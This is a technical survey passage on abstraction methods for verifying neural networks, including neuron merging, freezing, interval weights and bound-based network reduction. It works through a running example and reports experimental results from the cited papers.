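A proof about the abstract network must also hold for the original. One construction ensures this by making the abstract network's output at least as large as the original's for every input. Another gives the merged neurons a range of possible weights, so the abstract network's possible outputs always include the original's.

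### Merging that can only raise the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, consider a network N with one output that must never exceed some number c. They build a smaller network N′ with N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If the output of N′ never exceeds c, neither does the output of N. Many other properties fit this form after adding a few neurons. For robustness, we can add one ReLU for each incorrect label, which computes how far that label's score exceeds the correct label's score, and take the sum of these ReLUs as the output. The sum is positive exactly when some incorrect label scores higher than the correct one.

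The construction relies on knowing how each hidden neuron affects the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if lowering its value never lowers the output. The method determines this layer by layer from the signs of the weights, which often conflict. In the running example with x11 as the output, x9 and x10 are increasing. But raising x6 raises x7, which pushes the output up, and lowers x8, which pushes it down. The net effect never lowers x11, but the signs alone don't show this, so the method treats x6 as mixed.

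Duplicating mixed neurons solves this problem. Both copies of x6 compute max(0, x4), but one feeds only x7 and the other feeds only x8. The first copy is increasing and the second is decreasing. Duplication doesn't change the network's output. Elboher and colleagues work backwards from the output, separating neurons by whether they are increasing or decreasing and by the sign of their outgoing weights. They may therefore split a neuron into up to four copies, after which every hidden neuron belongs to one of four classes.

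Two neurons in the same layer and class can then merge:

- For increasing neurons, each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights. For decreasing neurons, it is the smaller.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

The paper sets all biases to zero for simplicity. A bias acts like the weight on an extra neuron whose value is always 1, so the merged neuron takes the larger or smaller bias by the same rule. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

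### Why the output cannot fall

The paper omits the proof that N′(x) ≥ N(x), but it is short. Let v and w be two increasing neurons, with incoming weights ai and bi, and let ui ≥ 0 be the values of the preceding layer. Leaving out the biases, the merged neuron computes

t = max(0, Σ max(ai, bi) · ui).

Because ui is not negative, max(ai, bi) · ui is at least as large as both ai · ui and bi · ui. So t is at least as large as both v and w.

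If v and w feed some neuron in the next layer with weights p and q, the merged neuron contributes (p + q)t = pt + qt. N′ therefore computes what N would compute if we raised both v and w to t. Both neurons are increasing, so raising them cannot lower the output. For decreasing neurons, t is at most v and at most w, and lowering both values to t cannot lower the output either. Each merge preserves the classes, so the inequality holds after any number of merges.

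The proof requires the preceding layer's values to be non-negative. ReLU outputs always are, but network inputs can be negative. Elboher and colleagues use this condition when they explain an example, but they state their lemma for every input without it.

The running example shows that the condition matters. If we merge x5 with the increasing copy of x6, the larger weights are 1 and 1, so the merged neuron computes max(0, x1 + x2). At the input (0, −1), the merged neuron outputs 0, although x6 is 1. As a result, x11 falls from 2 to 1, so the merged network no longer over-approximates the original.

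Shifting the inputs solves the problem. The numbers x1 + 1 and x2 + 1 lie in [0, 2], and in terms of them

x3 = (x1 + 1) + (x2 + 1) − 2 and x4 = (x1 + 1) − (x2 + 1).

The larger weights are again 1 and 1, and the larger bias is 0. The merged neuron now computes x1 + x2 + 2, which is never below x5 or x6. Pixel values between 0 and 1 need no shift.

### The running example, merged and split

Let us merge only x9 and x10. Both have a weight of 1 from x5, and their weights from x6 are 1 and −1, of which the larger is 1. Their outgoing weights add up to 2, so the new output is

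2 · max(0, x5 + x6) + 1.

Since x5 + x6 is at most 2, the merged network's exact maximum output is 5, the same as the original network's. The two networks still differ at individual inputs. At (1, 0), x5 and x6 are both 1, so the merged network outputs 5 instead of 3.

If we also merge the neurons in the first hidden layer, each hidden layer has a single neuron, and the output becomes 4(x1 + x2 + 2) + 1. This reaches 17 at (1, 1), above the original maximum of 5.

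Suppose we want to prove that x11 stays below 6 and start from this smallest network. The verifier finds a violation at (1, 1), where the output is 17. The original network outputs 5 on the same input, so the counterexample is spurious and the abstract network needs refinement. Splitting the first-layer neuron back into x5 and x6 gives the previous network, whose maximum output is 5, which proves the property with x9 and x10 still merged. If we had split the second-layer neuron instead, the output at (1, 1) would still be 13, and we would need another round of refinement.

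Repeated refinement eventually restores every original neuron. With a complete verifier, the procedure therefore always ends in a proof or a real counterexample.

The classes depend on the chosen output, so a different property needs a different merged network. To show that the first label always wins, we take x12 − x11 = −x9 − 1 as the output and prove that it is always negative. For this output, x5 and x6 are both decreasing. To merge them, we take the smaller weights, 1 and −1, and the smaller bias, −2, which gives max(0, x1 − x2 − 2). This is 0 on the whole input square, so the merged network always outputs −1. This proves the property and gives the exact minimum margin, 1, with one neuron per hidden layer.

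### Choosing what to merge and split

Merging neurons loses little if their incoming weights are similar. Elboher and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The weights of the first and third neurons differ by at most 1, less than those of any other pair, so one of their two strategies merges these neurons first. This strategy also tests the abstract network on a set of sample inputs and stops merging as soon as the network violates the property on one of them. The other strategy merges as many neurons as it can.

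To choose a split, the method compares the original and merged neurons on the spurious counterexample. Suppose all three neurons in the example have merged into one with weights (4, −1), and the counterexample is (1, 0). The original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. Each original neuron's score is the largest difference between its weights and the merged neuron's, multiplied by the difference between their values. The scores are 3 · 3 = 9, 0 and 2 · 2 = 4, so the method separates the first neuron, which has the highest score.

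The experiments used the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each has 300 hidden neurons, which duplication can increase to 1,200. The complete verifier Marabou analysed the merged networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Merging as much as possible was almost always faster than stopping early, so the next comparison uses that strategy. Its median times cover only queries that Marabou solved both with and without merging.

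| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on required behaviour | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging solved more of the required-behaviour queries than Marabou alone, but it failed on 88 more of the robustness queries. The median doesn't reflect these failures because it excludes queries on which merging timed out. If the first abstract networks are too coarse, the verifier has to solve a series of increasingly large networks, some of which may be larger than the original.

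The last abstract network averaged 104 neurons for the robustness queries, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs. For the required-behaviour queries it averaged 385, so the time saved there did not come from having fewer neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

### Reusing work after a split

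After each split of a merged neuron, the verifier starts again on a nearly identical network. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some of the earlier results. Marabou splits ReLUs into active and inactive phases, as in branch and bound. Suppose it has shown that the abstract network has no violation when a merged increasing neuron t is active, and refinement then splits t into v and w. The method records that v and w cannot both be active in a violation of the refined network. If Marabou later assumes that v is active, it can set w to inactive without checking the case where both are active.

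This is sound because the input of t is at least as large as the inputs of v and w. If v and w were both active in a violation, t would be active too. The abstract network's output would be at least as high, so that network would also violate the property, which Marabou has already ruled out. The inequality also supports a stronger rule that v and w must both be inactive in any violation, since t is active whenever either of them is.

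The method can use such a result only if the verifier is in matching branches of the two searches. The earlier layers must have the same splits in both searches, and the verifier must already have set every increasing neuron in later layers to active and every decreasing neuron to inactive.

In a test of 1,080 queries on the collision-avoidance networks, with a two-hour limit per query, timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. It visited about a fifth fewer search states on average, but the extra bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time. The new version also requires changes to the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

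### Merging and freezing

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of copies from four to two. Two are enough because the proof above uses only whether a neuron is increasing or decreasing, not the signs of its outgoing weights.

Besides merging neurons, the tool NARv can remove them by freezing, which replaces an increasing neuron with an upper bound on its value, or a decreasing neuron with a lower bound. Since the bound is a constant, its contribution can be added to the biases of the next layer and the neuron removed. This is guaranteed not to lower the network's output on the input region where the bounds hold. The guarantee is therefore limited to that region, as it is for merging when the merged weights are set using bounds for a region.

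Freezing loses less precision than merging when two neurons have very different weights. In one of the paper's examples, the original network outputs 5 for one input. Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

In the running example, x9 is at most 2. Freezing it at this value changes the output to x10 + 3. At (1, 0), this gives the correct value, 3, while merging x9 and x10 gives 5. At (−1, 0), freezing still gives 3, but the correct value is 1, which merging gives. Freezing x9 at 4, the looser upper bound from the box analysis, would make the output x10 + 5, which can reach 7.

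NARv computes the bounds once, on the original network. It then repeatedly selects the neuron with the smallest estimated value and either freezes it or merges it with another neuron, whichever seems to lose less precision. Refinement can split a merged neuron or restore a frozen one.

The order of these steps matters when they affect adjacent layers. Suppose one neuron feeds two others with weights 1 and 3, a second feeds the same two with weights 3 and 1, and all these weights lead to increasing neurons. Merging the two feeding neurons first adds their weights, giving 4 and 4, and merging the two receiving neurons then takes the larger weight, which is 4. Merging the receiving neurons first gives 3 and 3, and merging the feeding neurons then adds these to 6. Both results are sound, but undoing the steps in the wrong order can leave a network that no longer over-approximates the original.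 NARv therefore records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

Liu and colleagues tested NARv with Marabou on two image classifiers, one for MNIST with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one for CIFAR-10 with six layers of 100. They ran 25 robustness queries on the first network and 12 on the second for each region size, with a limit of ten hours per query.

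| Network | Largest change per pixel | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with NARv | Average time alone | Average time with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 s | 2,458 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 8,824 s | 1,582 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 4 | 8 | 28,516 s | 12,545 s |
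| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,242 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,201 s |

Because the averages count each timeout as ten hours, the seven queries that NARv solved at 0.003 on CIFAR-10 took only about seven minutes each. The other five ran out of time, so merging and freezing helped a great deal on some queries and not enough on others. On the easiest MNIST queries, the overhead outweighed the benefit. NARv also helped Planet, another complete solver, raising the number of CIFAR-10 queries it solved from 1 to 21 out of 48.

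On 900 robustness queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with input changes of up to 0.01, NARv and the earlier merging tool solved nearly the same number. NARv took 50 seconds on average, compared with 629 and 1,373 for the earlier tool's two strategies. For changes of up to 0.04, with an hour allowed per query, NARv solved 886 queries. The earlier tool solved 327 when it stopped merging early and 233 when it merged as much as possible, the opposite of the 2019 ranking. NARv's final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, fewer than the original 300, while the earlier tool's had between 684 and 887. Liu and colleagues did not report results for Marabou alone on these queries, so it is unclear whether NARv was faster than using no abstraction.

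### Interval weights

The constructions above bound a single output from one side. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) gives a construction that bounds every output from both sides and can merge any neurons in a hidden layer, without copying or classifying them. The abstract network is an interval neural network, in which each weight and bias can take any value in a given interval. One input can therefore lead to many outputs, and the abstraction is sound if the original network's output for that input is always one of them.

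The incoming weight of a merged neuron is the smallest interval that contains the original incoming weights. Its outgoing weight is the smallest interval that contains the original outgoing weights, multiplied by the number of merged neurons. Without this factor, the abstraction would be unsound. For example, if two neurons have the value 1 and each feeds the next neuron with weight 1, they contribute 2 in total, but a merged neuron with value 1 and weight 1 would contribute only 1.

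The proof lets the merged neuron take the average value of the neurons it replaces. Let n neurons have values v1 to vn, none of them negative, and outgoing weights w1 to wn. If their average value m is positive, the merged neuron makes the same contribution with the weight

w = (w1v1 + … + wnvn)/m.

The values add up to nm, so the sum in the numerator lies between nm times the smallest weight and nm times the largest. Dividing by m shows that w lies between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest, which is the permitted interval. If m is 0, all the values are 0 and any weight works.

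The merged neuron must also be able to reach the average value. If its incoming weights change gradually from those of the neuron with the smallest value to those of the neuron with the largest, its value passes through everything in between, including the average, because ReLU is continuous. Repeating this argument layer by layer gives weights that reproduce the original output.

In the running example, merging x5 and x6 into a neuron m gives

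m = max(0, x1 + w · x2), x7 = 2m and x8 = s · m,

with w in [−1, 1] and s in [−2, 2]. At the input (1, 1), x5 is 2 and x6 is 0, so their average is 1. Choosing w = 0 gives m = 1, and choosing s = 2 gives x7 = x8 = 2, as in the original network.

If we evaluate this network with intervals, m lies in [0, 2], x7 in [0, 4] and x8 in [−4, 4]. After the ReLUs, x9 and x10 both lie in [0, 4], so x11 lies in [1, 9]. A more precise analysis of the merged network can't improve on this, since choosing w = 1 and s = 2 at (1, 1) gives x11 = 9. Boxes on the original network give [1, 7], and the true range is [1, 5], so removing one neuron lost a lot of precision here. We can still use the merged network to prove that the first label wins, because x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 lies in [1, 5].

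Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal compute the output range by mixed integer linear programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that can only be 0 or 1. These variables represent the phases of the ReLUs. The encoding avoids products of unknown weights and unknown neuron values by using the lower end of each weight interval in one constraint and the upper end in another. This is correct for hidden neurons, whose values are never negative. For a negative input the two ends must be swapped, so a verifier has to shift such inputs or treat them separately.

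The experiment used a collision-avoidance network, with 2 to 32 abstract neurons and 30 random groupings for each number. The commercial solver Gurobi did not finish on the original network but finished on the merged ones. As the number of abstract neurons increased, the upper bound on the output fell sharply at first, and the solving time rose steeply later. The bound also depended on the grouping, and with only two abstract neurons it varied by a factor of two between random groupings. The experiment measured output ranges but did not test whether they were tight enough to prove useful properties.

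### Other activation functions and weight sets

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, generalise this construction. They replace each weight matrix by a set of possible matrices, which can be a box, an octagon or a general polyhedron, and they ask for which activation functions the result is sound. Two conditions are sufficient:

- The activation function never outputs a negative number.
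- For any inputs a1 ≤ … ≤ an, there is a number b between a1 and an at which the function equals the average of its values at a1 to an.

Every continuous function meets the second condition. ReLU and the sigmoid meet both, while tanh and the leaky ReLU fail the first.

The paper illustrates the problem with a small network whose activation function is g. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons h1 = g(x) and h2 = g(−x), and three outputs h1 + h2, h1 and h2. Merging the hidden neurons gives one neuron h = g(wx), with w in [−1, 1]. The outputs become 2h, sh and th, with s and t in [0, 2].

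Let g be a leaky ReLU that halves negative inputs. For x = 1, h1 is 1 and h2 is −0.5, so the original outputs are (0.5, 1, −0.5). The merged network can't produce these outputs because it multiplies the same h by non-negative weights, so no two of its outputs have opposite signs. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that a similar counterexample exists for every activation function that takes both positive and negative values, provided the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals.

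For the second condition, let g(x) be x if x is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the first output should be 1. But h can only be 0 or 1, so the merged network's first output is 0 or 2.

If the activations never fall below some number −C, we can handle negative values by adding C to each activation and subtracting its effect in the next layer. For tanh, C = 1 always works. In the leaky ReLU example with x in [−1, 1], C = 0.5 is enough. The hidden values at x = 1 become 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. The merged network multiplies this average by the weights 2, 2 and 0, then subtracts 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to give (0.5, 1, −0.5), as required.

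Octagons and polyhedra can also record how weights vary together. In the small network, the outgoing weights are (2, 2, 0) if the merged neuron stands for h1 and (2, 0, 2) if it stands for h2. The last two always add up to 2. An octagon can store this fact, which intervals lose, and so ensure that the second and third outputs add up to the first, as in the original network. However, an octagon needs a much larger description. A 50 × 50 weight matrix has 2,500 entries, so an octagon might relate more than three million pairs of weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur give no experiments, so it is unclear whether the extra precision justifies the larger description.

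### Merging neurons that behave alike

Neurons with different weights can have nearly the same values on the inputs that matter. *DeepAbstract* (2020), by Ashok and colleagues, runs the network on some inputs and merges neurons that behave similarly on them. This can make the network much smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, and the paper describes how to transfer verification results back to the original network. LiNNA, a later tool, allows more merging by replacing a neuron with a linear combination of other neurons in its layer.

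Neurons that behave similarly on sample inputs may behave differently on other inputs. If every sample in the running example had x2 = 0, x5 and x6 would look identical, although they differ by 2 at (1, 1). Replacing one neuron with another can also lower the output, so a proof about the smaller network does not automatically apply to the original. To apply it, a verifier has to bound the error that the replacement causes over the whole input region.

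For example, let x1 range over [−1, 1] and x2 over [−0.1, 0.1], and replace x6 by x5. Since x3 and x4 differ by 2x2, the replacement changes the neuron's value by at most 0.2. This changes x7 and x8 by at most 0.2 each, and ReLU cannot increase the difference, so x11 changes by at most 0.4. The smaller network computes x11 as 2x5 + 1, which is at most 3.2. Adding the error of 0.4 gives an upper bound of 3.6 on the original output, whose true maximum is 3.2. If x2 ranges over [−1, 1] instead, the same calculation allows an error of 4, and the bound rises to 9.

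Bounding the error this way makes the method sound, but a proof may fail because of the error bound rather than the network. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepAbstract relies on a particular verification engine and has no refinement step for such cases, so it is incomplete.

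## Merging guided by propagated bounds

A merging abstraction that must hold for every input often has to be very coarse. It can be much tighter if it only has to hold for one input region. An analyser can then propagate bounds from that region, find the neurons whose values hardly vary, and remove them from the network.

### Turning neurons into interval biases

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, begin with an interval for each neuron that contains all its values on the region. They group neurons into merge buckets. A bucket with value y and tolerance δ contains the neurons whose whole interval lies in [y − δ, y + δ]. The method deletes these neurons and adds everything they could have contributed to the biases of the next layer. If the removed neurons have intervals [li, ui] and feed a neuron in the next layer with weights wi,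 that neuron's bias b becomes the interval

b + w1[l1, u1] + … + wn[ln, un].

In the running example, let x1 and x2 both range over [0.4, 0.6]. Then x5 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x6 in [0, 0.2]. Removing x6 gives

x7 = x5 + [0, 0.2] and x8 = x5 + [−0.2, 0].

The margin between the two scores is x9 + 1, which now lies in [1.8, 2.4], so the first label has the higher score on the whole region. The exact range of the margin is [1.8, 2.2].

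The bounds are looser for x11, which contains x7 + x8. In the original network x6 cancels in this sum, but in the reduced network the two biases can vary independently, so the bounds on x11 are [2.4, 3.6] instead of [2.6, 3.4].

The construction is sound because, for any input in the region, each removed neuron's true value lies in its interval. Its contribution is therefore one of the values the new bias can take, and when the bias takes that value, the next layer computes what it did before. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the reduced network's possible outputs include the original output. The argument holds for any activation function applied to each neuron separately, including tanh and the leaky ReLU, whose negative outputs cause problems for interval weights.

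The guarantee does not hold outside the region. At the input (0, −1), x6 is 1, above its interval of [0, 0.2]. The reduced network puts x11 in [1, 1.2] there, but the original network outputs 2. The intervals remain correct on any part of the region, so a verifier that splits the region can use the same reduced network for all the pieces.

The error from removing neurons depends on how wide their intervals are and how large their weights are, not on how similar their values are, even though the method looks for neurons with similar values. The formula uses each neuron's own interval and weights, so two neurons with constant values of 0.1 and 0.9 could both be removed without any loss. Small errors can still add up. With δ = 0.01, removing 100 neurons with weights of 1 can widen the next neuron's range by 2.

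If the method removes an entire layer, later layers no longer depend on the inputs. In the running example with the full input square, removing x5 and x6 puts x7 in [0, 4] and x8 in [−2, 2], the same bounds that box analysis gives. Ladner and Althoff point out this extreme case in the first version of their paper, *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*.

### Choosing which neurons to remove

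Static buckets are placed at the values where an activation function levels off: 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU. With δ = 0, the ReLU bucket contains only neurons that are inactive on the whole region, so removing them does not change the network's output there. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a lossless reduction of this kind for all stable ReLUs, including those that are always active.

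Dynamic buckets can be placed at any value, which is useful for convolutional networks. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have similar colours, so the neurons that process them have similar values, but these values need not be near 0 or 1.

The method needs a layer's bounds before it can shrink the layer. It computes them by propagating only the box around the current zonotope one layer ahead, because propagating the full zonotope would take the computation that shrinking the layer is meant to save. After choosing which neurons to remove, it propagates the zonotope through the remaining ones. The box bounds can be wider than the zonotope's, so the method may miss some neurons that it could have removed.

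The method chooses δ automatically. It starts with a very small target for the share of neurons to keep and finds a matching δ by binary search. If the proof fails, it raises the target and tries again, returning to the original network if necessary.

### How much the networks shrink

Ladner and Althoff tested the method in CORA, using zonotopes and 100 correctly classified images for each image network. On three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, only 5 to 15 percent of the neurons remained on average, and verification still succeeded for every image. Each pixel could change by at most 0.01. According to the first version of the paper, many ReLUs in these networks output zero, which makes the networks unusually easy to shrink.

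The next table shows how the tolerance affected two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons, for pixel changes of up to 0.005. It gives the number of verified images as a share of the number that could be verified using the original network.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
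| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The size of the ReLU network hardly depends on δ, because most of the removed neurons are inactive and disappear at any tolerance. For the sigmoid network, a larger δ removes many more neurons but eventually makes proofs fail. The first version of the paper reported only 23 percent of images verified for the sigmoid network and 27 percent for the ReLU network at δ = 0.1, so the results also depend on implementation details.

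On three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the automatic search kept about 10 percent of the neurons on average. The first version's experiments reduced a much larger CIFAR-10 network, with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, to 25 percent of its neurons and still verified all the images.

The time fell roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Shrinking the input image as well saved even more time. On a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, this left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and reduced the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

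The gains were smaller on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, whose input regions are wide. For one property, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network once on the whole region, keeping 61 percent of its neurons, and reused the reduced network for every piece that the verifier split off. This cut the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. They compare their method with an earlier tool based on interval weights. That tool could shrink such networks to 10 neurons, but its output ranges had a radius of up to 10^17, far too wide to prove anything.

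A reduced network can also be reused when it controls a physical system that settles into a steady state. In a quadrotor example, Ladner and Althoff took the set of reachable states after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller on that set. The reduced controller was valid for 60 percent of the remaining steps. Whenever the states left the enlarged set, the analysis switched back to the original controller.

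### Checkable proofs in two parts

When a verifier works on a reduced network, a checkable proof must also cover the reduction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a two-part proof. One part shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original on the input region.

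The verifier Marabou can already produce proofs for ordinary networks. It can handle an interval bias by adding constraints, replacing the neuron's equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. Alternatively, it can add a variable by treating the bias as an extra input that ranges over the interval.

A program checks the reduction layer by layer, starting from the original network with every bias b written as the interval [b, b]. It confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each new interval bias equals the removed neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. This takes only simple arithmetic, so the program can use exact fractions.

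In the paper's example, a network has four inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, which must never be negative. Three of the inputs range over [0.9, 1.1] and the fourth is fixed at 1. Three hidden neurons have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Removing them adds

1 · [0, 0] + 1 · [0, 0] − 5 · [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

to the output's bias, which was 0. The two remaining neurons have bounds [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2], with weights −5 and 1. The paper gives the output range as [−0.05, 0.45], but these numbers add up to [−0.25, 0.65]. The stated range would be correct if the last neuron's bounds were [1.6, 1.8]. Either range includes negative numbers, so the bounds alone don't prove the property. The paper's sample proof covers only the reduction, so it doesn't settle the question either.

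The paper makes another slip when it explains how to encode the example for Marabou, using the output range [−0.05, 0.45] as the bias instead of [−0.55, −0.45]. With that bias and the printed neuron bounds, the abstract network's output would lie in [0.25, 1.55]. The original network outputs 0.2 when all four inputs are 1, so the abstract network would no longer over-approximate it. A checker that recomputed the bias would reject this reduction.

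Producing proofs slows a verifier down, so the proposed procedure first uses any verifier to look for a reduced network that satisfies the property. It generates the two parts of the proof only after finding one. If the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, or if generating the proof fails, the procedure refines the network and tries again.

Marabou can already produce proofs and CORA can already reduce networks, but Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the combined procedure. They expect smaller networks to have shorter proofs, since the length of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of case splits. They leave measurements of proof size, verification time and checking time to future work.

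### Explanations that start from a small network

Reduced networks can also help explain a classifier's decisions. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features (pixels, for an image) that guarantees the label when held at their original values, even if the other features vary within a permitted range. In the running example, the network always outputs the first label, so even the empty set is sufficient.

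The standard method for finding a small explanation starts with all the pixels and tries to release them one at a time. If a verifier proves that the label stays the same when a pixel varies along with those already released, that pixel is left free. Otherwise, it stays in the explanation. This takes one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. The result is minimal, in that no further pixel can be released, but trying the pixels in a different order might give a smaller set.

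Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, run these queries on reduced networks. If the reduced network keeps its label, so does the original, and the pixel can be released. If the query fails, the method runs the counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, the pixel must stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the method restores some neurons and repeats the query.

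Every released pixel enlarges the input region, so the method must build a new reduced network for the next query. It starts at the size that last worked, because later queries tend to be harder.

A small example in the paper has three inputs with values 0, 1 and 1, each of which may vary between 0 and 1. The network chooses the second label, and fixing the third input alone guarantees this. But when all three hidden neurons are merged, the first score lies in [4, 28] and the second in [17, 59]. These ranges overlap, so the query fails. When only two neurons are merged, the ranges are [8, 22] and [37, 55], and the query succeeds. For simplicity, the example gives merged neurons a common interval, whereas the actual construction keeps a separate interval for each neuron.

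Unlike the two-part proofs, this method has been implemented, by Bassan and colleagues in CORA. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table compares it with the standard method on the full network. The last two columns show the average explanation size when the team stopped both methods early, after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

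| Dataset | Time to finish, standard | Time to finish, with refinement | Pixels at time limit, standard | Pixels at time limit, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end, so the benefit is speed. Stopping early still gives a sufficient explanation, but it may not be minimal. Even with refinement, explaining a single traffic sign took almost three hours on average.

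Bassan and colleagues also tried reduced networks of a fixed size. On MNIST, the best of these kept half the neurons and left 286 pixels at the time limit, compared with 204 when refinement could change the size. On CIFAR-10, a fixed network with 90 percent of its neurons left 311 pixels, almost the same as the 308 with refinement.

The minimality guarantee depends on the verifier. If an incomplete verifier can neither prove a query on the full network nor find a real counterexample, the pixel has to stay in the explanation even though it may be unnecessary. The explanation is still sufficient, because the method releases a pixel only after a proof.

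Methods that only sample the other pixels' values give no such guarantee. On 100 images per dataset, the widely used sampling method Anchors produced sufficient explanations for 25 percent of MNIST images, 3 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 17 percent of traffic signs, taking about a second or less per image. Another sampling method, SIS, did worse on all three datasets and took 323 seconds per image on MNIST, longer than either method based on verification.

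## The two kinds of abstraction compared

*A Review of Abstraction Methods Toward Verifying Neural Networks*, by Boudardara and colleagues, distinguishes methods that abstract the activation functions from methods that reduce the size of the model. This is much the same as the distinction between propagating sets and merging neurons. A verifier can combine the two by propagating sets through a merged network.

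### One bound on four networks

The table gives the upper bound on x11, the first score in the running example, for the original network and three abstractions of it. The true maximum of x11 is 5.

| Network | Boxes | Zonotopes | Linear bounds | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| x10 replaced by its interval, [0, 2] | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| x9 and x10 merged | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
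| One neuron per hidden layer | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Merging x9 and x10 gives the output 2 · max(0, x5 + x6) + 1. The merge loses no precision on the query, because x5 + x6 never exceeds 2 and the output is therefore at most 5, but only the exact solver finds this bound. Linear bounds show only that x5 + x6 is at most x1 + 2, which can reach 3. The merged neuron's outgoing weight of 2 doubles this error of 1, so the output bound is 7.

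Suppose x11 must stay below 6. Linear bounds on the original network prove this, and so does an exact solver on the merged network. Linear bounds on the merged network fail to prove it, because the analysis then includes the imprecision from both the merging and the linear bounds.

Merging reduces the exact solver's work. Once a box analysis has shown that x7 is never negative, the original network has three unstable ReLUs, so the solver has up to eight cases to check. The merged network has two, which gives up to four cases. The smallest network has none, so even a box analysis is exact on it, and the whole error of 12 comes from merging.

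Tighter propagation can also make up for the loss. The joint constraint x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1 bounds the merged network's output by 2(x1 + 1) + 1, which is at most 5.

### Regions, properties and refinement

Merging methods give different guarantees, so the next table separates methods whose guarantees hold for all inputs from those that use bounds for one region.

| | Propagating sets | Merging for all inputs | Merging for one region |
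|---|---|---|---|
| What it approximates | The values of each layer | The weights and the number of neurons | The contribution of the removed neurons |
| Where it holds | The chosen region | All inputs, after a shift if some are negative | The chosen region |
| What one abstraction can serve | Many properties on the region | Many regions, but only one output if it uses increasing and decreasing neurons | Many properties on the region and its parts |
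| Activation functions | Any that the analyser can enclose | Mainly ReLU | Any applied to each neuron separately |
| Work that remains | Checking the final enclosure | Verifying the smaller network | Verifying the smaller network |
| How to refine it | Split cases, tune slopes, add constraints | Split merged neurons | Restore removed neurons |

The second and third rows matter when someone has many questions about one network. If both inputs of the running example range over [−2, 2], the network with x9 and x10 merged is still a valid over-approximation, and its maximum is 9, the same as the original network's. Propagation has to start again from the new region, and DeepPoly's bound becomes 10.

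Propagation is better for checking a new property on the same region, because one zonotope for the outputs bounds both x11 and x11 − x12. The merged network bounds only x11, and only from above. Refinement also makes a merged network less useful for other regions, because it splits neurons in response to counterexamples from one query. The refined network may be too coarse for the next region, or larger than necessary.

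The third column is restricted to ReLU partly because of which tools exist. The argument for merging increasing and decreasing neurons works for any non-decreasing, non-negative activation function, including the sigmoid. Interval weights allow still more functions after a shift. But the published tests of both constructions used fully connected ReLU networks.

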